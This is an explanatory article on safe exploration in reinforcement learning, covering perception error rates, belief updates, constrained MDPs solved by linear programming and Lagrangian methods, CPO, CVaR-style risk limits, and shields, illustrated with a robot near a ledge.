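# Safe exploration and constrained Markov decision processes when the agent's perception makes errors

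## What is safe exploration, and why does misreading the state matter?

Safe exploration is the problem of keeping a reinforcement learning agent within a safety limit while it is still learning. The agent, which is a program or a robot controlled by one, improves its behaviour by trying actions and recording the results. Engineers usually either limit the agent's expected harm, which turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process, or add a shield that blocks unsafe actions before they are carried out. Both methods usually assume that the agent knows what situation it is in. An agent that relies on a camera and a neural network has only the network's estimate of its situation, which is sometimes wrong.

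### Learning by trial and error

The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, and the world moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). The agent also receives a reward R(s, a), a number by which the designer expresses how desirable that action is in that state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so that the earlier history adds nothing. A policy π is a rule that takes the state and returns an action, or a probability for each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with a discount on the later ones:

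G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. On that reading, an agent that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 looks about two seconds ahead. If the designer discounts harm in the same way as reward, harm that comes much later than that counts for little.

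If the agent knew T and R, it could compute a good policy. In reinforcement learning it usually does not know them, so it has to explore by taking actions that do not look best on present knowledge, to find out what they do. Common exploration rules occasionally choose an action at random, or treat whatever the agent has not yet tried as if it were good. Neither rule accounts for danger. This hardly matters in a video game, where the worst outcome is a lost life or a low score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda, contrasts the game with a robot helicopter that may fly into the ground, and with actions that trap the agent in states it cannot leave.

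Mathematical work on exploration long avoided the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming ergodicity, which means that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. The assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash, because no policy can return it to flight afterward. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) write in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems "would break before any reasonable exploration has taken place".

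Danger also does not always show when the agent acts. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) uses a simplified simulation of a gas turbine, where more fuel gives more power but also causes humming in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. The humming at each step is roughly its previous value times twice the fuel level, and the controller can change the fuel level by only 0.05 per step. If the fuel level is 0.9 and the controller starts to cut it at once, the humming still grows almost tenfold over the eight steps needed to reach 0.5, where growth stops. Many states of this simulated turbine therefore look harmless by their current reward although damage is already inevitable.

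### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

A learning method can do a great deal of damage before it reaches a safe policy. Whether that is acceptable depends on where the learning happens. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) distinguish training in a simulator, where a crash does no harm and only the final policy has to be safe, from learning in the real environment, where every intermediate policy has to be safe as well. They reserve the term safe exploration for the stricter requirement. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, likewise requires the agent to respect its constraints in normal operation and "also during the initial learning period". A good simulator removes much of the problem, but engineers seldom have one that is accurate enough for robots and cars, and a policy trained in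 simulation still meets unfamiliar situations after its release.

The stricter requirement can be met only with prior knowledge. An agent that has none can discover that an action is harmful only by taking it, so some violations are unavoidable, as Yang and colleagues point out. Every method of safe exploration therefore starts from something the designer supplies, such as a rough model of the dynamics, a region known to be safe or a cautious backup controller.

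The phrase "safe exploration" dates back to at least the 2008 turbine paper. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel gave it a formal meaning for MDPs: an exploring agent is safe if, when recalled at a random time, it could still return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed safe exploration among its open problems and called it arguably the most studied of them. Definitions of "safe" vary. Hans and colleagues require that a damaging transition never occur, Moldovan and Abbeel require that a return remain likely, and a constrained MDP requires that expected harm stay within a budget. All three define safety in terms of the true state of the world and the actions taken there, so errors in perceiving that state can affect whether the agent is safe.

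### Perception and its error rates

A robot does not receive the state s. It receives a raw sensor reading, say an image, and a perception component (nowadays usually a neural network) turns the image into a short report o, such as "ledge" or "clear". One true state can produce very many images, because light, weather and dirt on the lens all vary, and nobody can write down a usable probability for each possible picture. The common way round this is to leave the images out of the model altogether. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, following earlier work, summarise camera and network together by a single table of perception error rates,

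Z(o | s) = the probability that the report is o when the true state is s.

Each true state has its own row, and each row sums to one. Filling in the table requires a set of images whose true states are known. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. They sorted the aircraft's heading error into three classes, counted how the network classified 11,108 test images, and divided each count by the total for its true class.

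| True heading class | Test images | Reported as 0 | Reported as 1 | Reported as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

The network classifies 70% of all the images correctly, but that figure leaves out most of what a safety engineer would want to know. It almost always recognises class 1, but it recognises class 2 only about half the time and mostly mistakes the rest for class 0. The zero in the middle row is an estimate, like the other entries. That error did not occur in 2,101 images, but it may still be possible.

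Keeping separate error rates for each true state also helps when the agent changes its policy. The agent will then visit some states more often and others less, which changes its overall accuracy, but the chance of misreading a given state stays the same as long as the conditions do. When conditions vary, one table of rates may not be enough. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate table for each environment condition.

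The table shows how often the network reports each class for a given true state. The agent sees only the report, so it needs to know how likely each state is given that report, which can be a very different number. In the TaxiNet counts, the network reported class 1 for 4,360 images, of which only 2,010 truly belonged to that class. A report of class 1 was therefore correct only 46% of the time, even though the network correctly identifies 96% of class 1 images. This happens because class 0 is so common that its images misread as class 1 outnumber the genuine class 1 images.

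### Belief

Adding the reports and their error rates to an MDP gives a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The state still changes according to T, but the agent sees only reports drawn from Z. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the report always equals the state. A POMDP also covers sensors that make no errors but give too little information to identify the state. For example, a sharp picture of a door could have been taken in any of a dozen corridors.

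What the agent can have in place of the state is a belief, a probability for each possible true state given all the actions and reports so far. In symbols, bₜ(s) = Pr(sₜ = s | hₜ), where hₜ is the history up to step t. The agent need not store the history, because Bayes' rule allows it to compute the new belief from the old one in two moves. After action a it first predicts where the world has gone, without looking:

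u(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

Then the report o arrives, and the agent weights each state by how well it accounts for that report:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) u(s′) / N

N is the sum of Z(o | s′) u(s′) over all states s′, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. At the start there is no previous action, so a prior probability for each state replaces u, as in the formulas of *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021). A state gains probability if it was likely beforehand and tends to produce the report the agent received.

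The belief contains everything in the history that bears on the best choice of action, so in principle an agent can plan on beliefs as it would on states. In practice, the exact calculation is feasible only for small problems, and the belief is correct only if T, Z and the prior are correct.

### A robot near a ledge

Suppose a robot is near a ledge with probability 0.2 at each step, independently of earlier steps and its own actions. It can drive fast, for a reward of 2, or slowly, for a reward of 1. Driving fast near a ledge causes harm with probability 0.1, and nothing else causes harm. The designer allows at most 0.01 expected harms per step. A robot that always drives fast causes 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 expected harms per step, twice the limit, while one that always drives slowly causes none but gives up half the reward. A robot that can tell ledges from clear ground can earn more than the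 slow robot, without causing harm, by slowing down only near ledges.

The robot does this with a camera that misses 20% of ledges and raises a false alarm in 5% of clear steps. So Z("clear" | ledge) = 0.2 and Z("ledge" | clear) = 0.05, and the correct reports have probabilities 0.8 and 0.95. Because each step is independent of the last, earlier reports are of no use and the prediction u is always 0.2 for a ledge and 0.8 for clear ground. Bayes' rule gives

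Pr(ledge | "clear") = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05

Pr(ledge | "ledge") = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8

The same result in counts, for 1,000 typical steps:

| | Report "clear" | Report "ledge" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ledge | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| True clear ground | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

There is a ledge on one in twenty of the steps that the camera reports as "clear", and one in five of its "ledge" reports is a false alarm. The camera happens to report a ledge on 200 of 1,000 steps, which matches the actual number of ledges, so comparing only the totals would not reveal the errors.

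The 0.05 figure depends on both the camera and the terrain, and an exploring robot may well move onto terrain with more ledges. If half of all steps there are near a ledge, the chance of a ledge after a "clear" report from the same camera rises from 0.05 to about 0.17.

### Where a perception error can enter

*Reinforcement Learning* describes the general design of a learning agent as a loop. Observations update the agent's internal state, which the policy uses to choose actions and from which the agent computes its own rewards. The agent stores its observations, actions and rewards, and can learn a policy and a model of the world from them. Faulty observations can therefore corrupt the agent's choice of actions, its rewards and the data it learns from.

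Perception errors most obviously affect the policy's input. If a robot's camera reading is "clear" when there is a ledge ahead, the robot drives fast, and a shield that uses the same reading allows the action. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a shield can keep the system out of any state marked as a collision but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

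Errors can also enter the record of costs. An agent with a harm budget has to count its harms, and if it counts them with the same camera it uses to choose actions, it leaves out any harm the camera misses. The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has a related problem, because visible dirt on the floor is easy to measure but does not perfectly track whether the office is clean. Errors in the cost record can occur without errors in the policy's input, and vice versa. For example, a robot with a bad camera and a good bump sensor misjudges where it is but still counts its collisions accurately.

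Last, perception errors affect the data from which the agent learns the dynamics. An agent that does not know T estimates it by counting how often action a in state s led to state s′, and with a faulty camera it records some of those transitions under the wrong state. A misread image given to the policy spoils the action at that step, but a misread image in the training data enters the estimate of T and affects every belief, plan or shield computed from it, even on steps where the camera is right.

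## How does a constrained MDP express a safety limit, and how is it solved?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a second signal beside the reward. This signal, the cost c(s, a), records harm. The designer sets a budget d, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

maximise J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

The expectation E averages over the starting state, the world's random transitions and any randomness in the policy. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) takes this definition from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs and allows several costs, each with its own budget.

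A designer could instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, but it is usually easier to say how much harm is tolerable than how large the penalty should be. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, also value keeping harm separate from reward because an agent then cannot make up for harm by collecting more reward.

The robot near a ledge has a budget of 0.01 expected harms per step. All its steps are alike, so its expected discounted total harm is the expected harm per step divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the budget for that total is d = 1. The calculations below mostly use the per-step figures.

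### An exact solution by linear programming

If T, R and c are known and there are not too many states, a computer can solve a CMDP exactly. The total reward and cost are awkward functions of the policy, because a different action in one state changes how often the agent visits the others. They become simple weighted sums if the unknown is the occupancy measure,

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

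which is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The shares add up to one. The problem is then a linear programme:

maximise Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) ρ(s, a) for every state s′

ρ(s, a) ≥ 0

Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and the sums without a subscript run over all states s and actions a. The equation for s′ is a conservation rule, because the agent can be in s′ only if it started there or arrived from some state. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the total share of state s gives the policy's probability of choosing a in s.

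The factor (1 − γ) in the budget line is easy to omit. *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), a set of lecture notes, derives this programme but prints the budget without the factor. For γ = 0.99, that omission would allow a hundred times the intended harm. *Linear programming formulation*, another set of notes, leaves ρ unnormalised, so its budget of d is correct without the factor.

Suppose the robot's camera makes no errors. The robot's actions do not affect where ledges appear, so the conservation rule only requires the two ledge shares to add up to 0.2 and the two clear shares to 0.8. Driving fast on clear ground causes no harm, so it takes the whole 0.8. Near ledges, the budget requires 0.1 × ρ(ledge, fast) ≤ 0.01, so the fast share can be at most 0.1, which leaves 0.1 for the slow share. The robot therefore drives fast at half of all ledges.

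| Policy | Reward per step | Harm per step | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 1.0 | 0 | yes |
| Fast only near ledges | 1.2 | 0.02 | no |
| Fast only on clear ground | 1.8 | 0 | yes |
| Always fast | 2.0 | 0.02 | no |
| Fast on clear ground and at half of ledges | 1.9 | 0.01 | yes |

The first four rows list every deterministic policy, and the best one within the budget earns 1.8. To earn 1.9, the robot has to toss a coin at each ledge. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, whose corners are the deterministic policies. A linear objective always has a best corner, so an ordinary MDP never needs randomness. The budget cuts through the polytope and creates new corners between the old ones, and these new corners are randomized policies. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints some optimal policy uses at most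 M actions more than a deterministic one, so a single budget requires a random choice between two actions in at most one state.

Many engineers would rather not have a machine that acts at random in dangerous situations. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, acknowledges that random choices are hard to justify to customers or explain afterwards, and gives autonomous driving as an example. It also shows that banning them can lose as much reward as the difference between the best and the worst policy. Finding out whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large problem, whereas the linear programme is tractable.

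The same post shows that the best policy in a CMDP depends on where the agent starts, unlike in an ordinary MDP. In its example, the agent looks only one step ahead. From the left, it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 but scores −1 on a second signal whose average must not fall below zero. An agent that starts on the right scores 1 on both. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6, it should stay there one time in three. At 0.8, it should stay three times in four, because fewer starts on the right offset the −1 scores. A policy computed for one mix of starting states can therefore break the limit under another.

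The ledge robot uses its whole budget. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations* (2022), Liu, Guo and colleagues prove that, given a slightly enlarged class of policies, the optimal policy does the same whenever some policy that breaks the safety limit would earn more reward than the best policy that meets it. The optimal policy then has no margin for a misread state.

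### The price of harm

The linear programme has an unknown for every pair of state and action, which rules it out for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Most learning methods use the Lagrangian instead, which turns the limit into a charge:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising L means solving an ordinary MDP with reward R − λc. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of harm.

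Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches at price λ. It can never be lower than the best reward within the budget, because a policy that keeps to the budget pays no net charge. The dual problem is to find the price at which this upper bound is lowest. Near a ledge, driving fast is worth 2 − 0.1λ to the robot and driving slowly is worth 1, so fast is better below a price of 10 and slow is better above it. Per step, this gives

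g(λ) = 2 − 0.01λ for λ ≤ 10

g(λ) = 1.8 + 0.01λ for λ ≥ 10

The lowest point is at λ = 10, where g = 1.9, the same reward as in the linear programme's solution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the multiplier at the optimum as a shadow price, the rate at which the best value would improve if the limit were relaxed. If the designer raises the robot's budget from 0.010 to 0.011, its reward rises from 1.90 to 1.91, which is ten units of reward per unit of harm. Above a budget of 0.02, the robot can always drive fast, so raising the budget further does not increase its reward.

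Strong duality holds when the lowest upper bound equals the best reward within the budget, so the multiplier λ can replace the constraint without changing the optimal value. Strong duality is not obvious for CMDPs, because J is not a concave function of the policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved it for bounded rewards under the Slater condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly below the budget. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) had earlier shown that there is no gap for certain problems with countably many states. The 2019 proof uses the fact that any weighted average of two occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy, which makes the best achievable reward a concave function of the budget. At each interior point of this concave curve,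 a straight line touches it from above, and the slope of that line is λ. For the robot, the curve is 1.8 + 10d up to d = 0.02, with d counted per step, and flat after that.

The Slater condition also limits how large λ can be. If a policy earns J₀ and stays m below the budget, then λ is at most (J* − J₀)/m, where J* is the best reward within the budget. The robot that slows down at every ledge earns 1.8 and stays 0.01 below the budget, so λ ≤ (1.9 − 1.8)/0.01 = 10, which is the exact value here. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) uses a bound of this kind to choose a ceiling for λ in its algorithm. A designer who sets d = 0 to rule out all harm cannot obtain these guarantees, because no policy can stay below a budget of zero and the bound no longer applies.

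The theorem covers all possible policies, but a learning agent is limited to those its neural network can represent. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* notes that strong duality generally fails for such a restricted class. Paternain and colleagues argue that the duality gap is small if the network can approximate any policy closely. However, their bound on the resulting error in the occupancy measure is the approximation error divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and an approximation error of 0.01 in each state, the bound allows an error of 1 in the occupancy measure, where the largest possible error is 2.

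Knowing the right λ is not enough to find the right policy. At λ = 10 the robot gains equally from driving fast and slowly near a ledge, so an agent that maximises R − 10c may always drive fast, which causes twice the permitted harm. At λ = 9 it always drives fast, and at λ = 11 it slows down at every ledge. No fixed penalty makes the coin toss the only optimal policy. Achiam and colleagues saw a similar jump when they trained a simulated four-legged robot with fixed penalties. With a penalty coefficient of 1 it incurred very large constraint costs, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

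### Learning the price

Primal-dual methods adjust the policy and the price together. One round of the usual algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the policy's expected cost J_C from the records.
3. Change the policy so that it does better on the combined reward R − λc.
4. Replace λ by max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size. Overspending raises the price, and underspending lowers it, though never below zero.

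Suppose the robot starts with a Lagrange multiplier of 0, uses η = 100 with harm counted per step, and finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round. At first it always drives fast. This exceeds the harm limit by 0.01 per step, so the multiplier rises by 1 each round and reaches 10 after ten rounds. At 10, driving fast everywhere and driving slowly near ledges are equally good. If the robot chooses to drive slowly near ledges, its harm drops to 0, the multiplier falls to 9, and it goes back to driving fast everywhere. It then keeps alternating between the two policies. Over many rounds it averages a reward of 1.9 and a harm of 0.01, as it should, but neither policy alone is the solution, and for the first ten rounds it caused twice the permitted harm.

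Practical algorithms change the policy in small steps instead of solving for the best one, so the relative speed of the updates to the policy and the Lagrange multiplier matters. Paternain and colleagues describe methods that update the policy faster, which keeps it close to the best response to the current multiplier. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* instead proposes updating the multiplier faster, which keeps it close to the value that penalizes the current policy most.

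With either choice, the multiplier can lag behind a sudden change in behaviour. In the experiments of Achiam and colleagues, a primal-dual learner kept the four-legged robot roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. The multiplier needed to be higher for the new gait but could not rise in time, and the cost spiked. In their simpler environments, starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the cost down but could reduce the reward substantially.

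### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy within the safety limit or close to it. CPO computes a new Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the safety constraint, as part of each policy update instead of carrying one over from the previous update.

The difficulty is to predict what a new policy will cost before anyone has run it. CPO estimates this from runs of the current policy πₖ, using the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following πₖ, compared with following πₖ throughout. The update chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward subject to two conditions:

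J_C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

average KL divergence between the new policy and πₖ ≤ δ

The expectation takes states from runs of the old policy and actions from the new one. The KL divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. Limiting it defines a trust region, within which the old policy's states are still a fair sample of those the new policy will visit. CPO approximates the reward and the cost by linear functions of the network's parameters, solves the simplified problem, and shortens the step if the estimates show that it would break a condition. If no policy in the region meets the budget, CPO takes a recovery step that aims only to reduce cost.

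Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy exceeds the budget by at most

√(2δ) γ A / (1 − γ)²

where A is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy, in absolute value, in any state. The square in the denominator makes this a weak guarantee for long horizons. Take γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01, and an update that changes the robot's chance of driving fast near a ledge by 0.1, so that A = 0.01. The bound then allows an excess of 14 over a discounted budget of 1, although a robot that always drives fast has a total cost of only 2. The bound also ignores errors in estimating the advantages.

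The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated point mass, the four-legged robot and a humanoid to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. They also trained the point mass and the four-legged robot to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost near its limit in every task, while the primal-dual learner often overshot or undershot the limit. Researchers disagree about how to classify CPO. Wendl and colleagues list it among the methods that aim to keep every policy during training within the limit, while Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count it among those that are safe only once learning has converged.

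Two recent methods keep the average budget but enforce it differently. Wendl and colleagues end a simulated episode wherever a cautious backup policy would have to take over, which leaves an ordinary MDP with no penalty weight to tune. Vignola and colleagues learn several plausible models of the dynamics and require the policy to meet the budget in all of them.

### What an average budget permits

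A limit on expected cost applies to the average over many runs, so individual runs can exceed it. If the ledge robot follows its optimal policy for 100 steps, it causes one harm on average. The number of harms per run follows a binomial distribution, with none in about 37% of runs, exactly one in another 37%, and three or more in 8%.

The same average harm can also be spread less evenly across runs. Suppose the robot tosses its coin once at the start of each run and then either drives fast throughout or slows down at every ledge. Averaged over many runs, its reward and harm are the same as before, so the two robots are equivalent under a CMDP.

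| Robot, over runs of 100 steps | Expected harms | Runs with any harm | Runs with three or more | Average harms in the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin at each ledge | 1 | 63% | 8% | 3.4 |
| Tosses a coin once per run | 1 | 43% | 16% | 4.7 |
| Slows down at every ledge | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The robot that tosses once has fewer runs with any harm but twice as many with three or more harms. When costs cannot be negative, a limit on the average cost guarantees only that at most one run in ten has a cost of ten times the budget or more.

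A designer who cares about bad runs can limit something other than the average. Let C be the total cost of a run, ℓ a cost limit and κ a small probability. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, compare two such limits. The first is a limit on the probability of violation, Pr(C > ℓ) ≤ κ, which in finance has the name value at risk. With ℓ = 0 it limits the chance of any harm at all. The other is a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst κ share of runs:

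CVaR = minimum over x of ( x + E[max(0, C − x)] / κ ) ≤ ℓ

CVaR is the stricter measure. If the average cost of the worst 5% of runs is at most ℓ, then no more than 5% of runs can have a cost above ℓ, but a policy can meet this probability limit and still exceed the CVaR limit. For example, with ℓ = 3 and κ = 5%, the robot that tosses a coin at each ledge meets the probability limit because only 1.8% of its runs have more than three harms, but its CVaR of 3.4 is above the limit of 3. The robot that tosses once per run exceeds both limits.

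A probability limit counts a run with four harms and a run with forty as the same violation, so once the robot has exceeded the allowed number of harms, the limit gives it no reason to be careful for the rest of the run. CVaR avoids this in the worst runs, because each further harm raises their average.

A limit can also apply to every step. If the robot's chance of harm must not exceed 0.01 at any step, it can drive fast at only one ledge in ten, and its reward falls from 1.9 to 1.82. If it must never cause harm, it has to slow down at every ledge, and its reward is 1.8. The reward is lower because a per-step limit doesn't let safe steps on clear ground offset the risk at ledges, as an average limit does. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) adapts the trust-region approach to limits on individual states that must hold with high probability.

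### Learning under stricter limits

Some of these limits fit back into the CMDP form. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies a CVaR-type measure to the reward at each step instead of the total reward of a run. With the threshold x held fixed, the result is another bounded reward, so the duality theorem of Paternain and colleagues still applies. However, the measure describes bad steps and does not directly describe bad runs.

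A probability limit on whole runs also becomes a CMDP if a run costs 1 when C exceeds ℓ and 0 otherwise. But at κ = 0.02, an agent that just meets its limit gets a signal from only one run in fifty. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative noise in an estimate from such rare signals grows without bound as the permitted probability shrinks, and that CVaR has the same weakness.

Their own method, Canary, uses only the mean m and variance σ² of the cost, to which every run with some cost contributes. By Cantelli's inequality, for any distribution with m < ℓ,

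Pr(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − m)²)

and Canary keeps the right-hand side below κ. Because the variance depends on the whole run, the agent's state has to include the cost so far. The inequality must hold even for the worst possible distribution, which makes it cautious. For the robot that tosses a coin at each ledge, m = 1 and σ² = 0.99. At κ = 5% its runs meet the probability limit from ℓ = 3 and the CVaR limit from about 3.4, but Cantelli's inequality confirms this only from about 5.3.

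Tangri and Calliess tested the methods on three simulated tasks, with 30 training runs each. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot had to save battery power. In PointGoal, a point robot had to avoid hazards on the way to a goal. In IcyLake, an agent had to cross a small frozen lake without stepping on ice that incurs a cost. At most 2% of runs were allowed to exceed the cost limit. Each cell gives the share of runs that exceeded it in the second half of training, followed by the reward.

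| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 69.4%, 1321 | 51.2%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 1.00 |
| CPO, probability limit | 3.0%, 203 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 0.96 |
| CPPO, a Lagrangian method with a CVaR limit | 4.8%, 48 | 4.5%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO, a trust-region method with a CVaR limit | 3.8%, 123 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2%, 81 | 1.1%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 0.67 |

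Canary is the only method whose average violation rate stays clearly below 2% in all three tasks, but it gets much less reward. On EcoAnt its reward is 81, compared with 203 for CPO, which has 3.0% violations. The comparison somewhat disadvantages CPO, which was trained with the sparse 0-or-1 cost instead of the average budget used in its original experiments. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every Canary training run also ended up violating the Cantelli condition it was trained to satisfy. Violations stayed under 2% only because that condition is much stricter than the limit it stands in for.

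Some earlier work uses a less cautious formula, which assumes that costs follow a normal distribution. Given the same means and variances, that formula predicts a violation rate on EcoAnt about two million times lower than the one Tangri and Calliess measured.

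## How does a shield block unsafe actions when the state is known?

A learner with a harm budget can exceed it for many rounds before its policy settles. A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out. It works from the first step of training because the designer computes it before learning starts. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning from reactive synthesis, a field in which programs derive controllers from logical specifications.

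### From a safety rule to a table of allowed actions

One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds up to 100 litres. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve, which lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second while open. Between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out at all times. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time to limit wear. The learner tries to save heating energy but does not know in advance how energy use depends on the water level. The shield works without this information. The designer builds the shield in four steps.

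1. Write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so G(level < 100) forbids overflow. G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps. A program translates the rule into a safety automaton, a small machine that follows the run and enters an error state as soon as the rule is broken.
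2. Describe the environment by an abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states. It lists what can happen after each action, without probabilities. It may include events that never occur in reality, but it must not leave out any that do.
3. Combine the automaton and the abstraction into a game between the agent, which chooses actions, and the environment, which chooses among the possible outcomes. Mark the error states as dangerous. Then mark every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can move to a marked state, and repeat until nothing changes. The unmarked states form the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe for ever.
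4. For each state in the winning region, list the actions that keep the agent inside it whatever the environment does. This table is the shield.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield does not let the controller open the valve above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again. The marking in step 3 lets the shield account for these delayed effects, which would also be necessary for the gas turbine of Hans and colleagues. The marking takes time proportional to the size of the game, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

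Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule as long as the abstraction is correct. The agent always has an allowed action, because every state in the winning region has one. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, a violation would follow with positive probability whatever the agent did afterwards.

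These guarantees have two drawbacks. The construction gives an outcome with a probability of one in a million the same weight as one with a probability of one half. And if the shield observes something that the abstraction rules out, the construction counts the game as won, so the shield allows every action from then on.

The ledge robot's rule is that no harm may occur. Driving fast near a ledge can cause harm, so the shield blocks it and allows everything else. The robot then slows down at every ledge and gets a reward of 1.8 per step with zero harm, compared with 1.9 for the best policy under the budget.

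### Before or after the learner

A designer can place the shield before the learner, where it gives the learner a list of safe actions. The learner's problem is then an ordinary MDP with some actions removed. The learning algorithm has to accept such a list, and several common algorithms have versions that do.

The alternative is to place the shield after the learner, where it lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. This works even with a finished policy that no longer learns, and the agent need not know that the shield exists. If the agent is still learning, however, someone has to decide what it should learn from an action that never took place. Suppose the ledge robot proposes to drive fast near a ledge, the shield makes it drive slowly, and it receives a reward of 1. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two treatments of the rejected action:

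- The learner credits the reward of 1 to "fast" as well. Fast and slow then look equally good near ledges, and the robot has no reason to stop proposing "fast".
- The learner records a punishment for "fast". It can then learn to avoid the action without ever having caused harm, but nothing guarantees that the final policy avoids every unsafe action.

The shield has to stay in place after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the action the shield chose, since otherwise the learner associates rewards with the wrong actions.

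The learner can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues tested this in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent. Only the learner that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best path. The others, which proposed one action at a time or received punishments, settled on worse paths.

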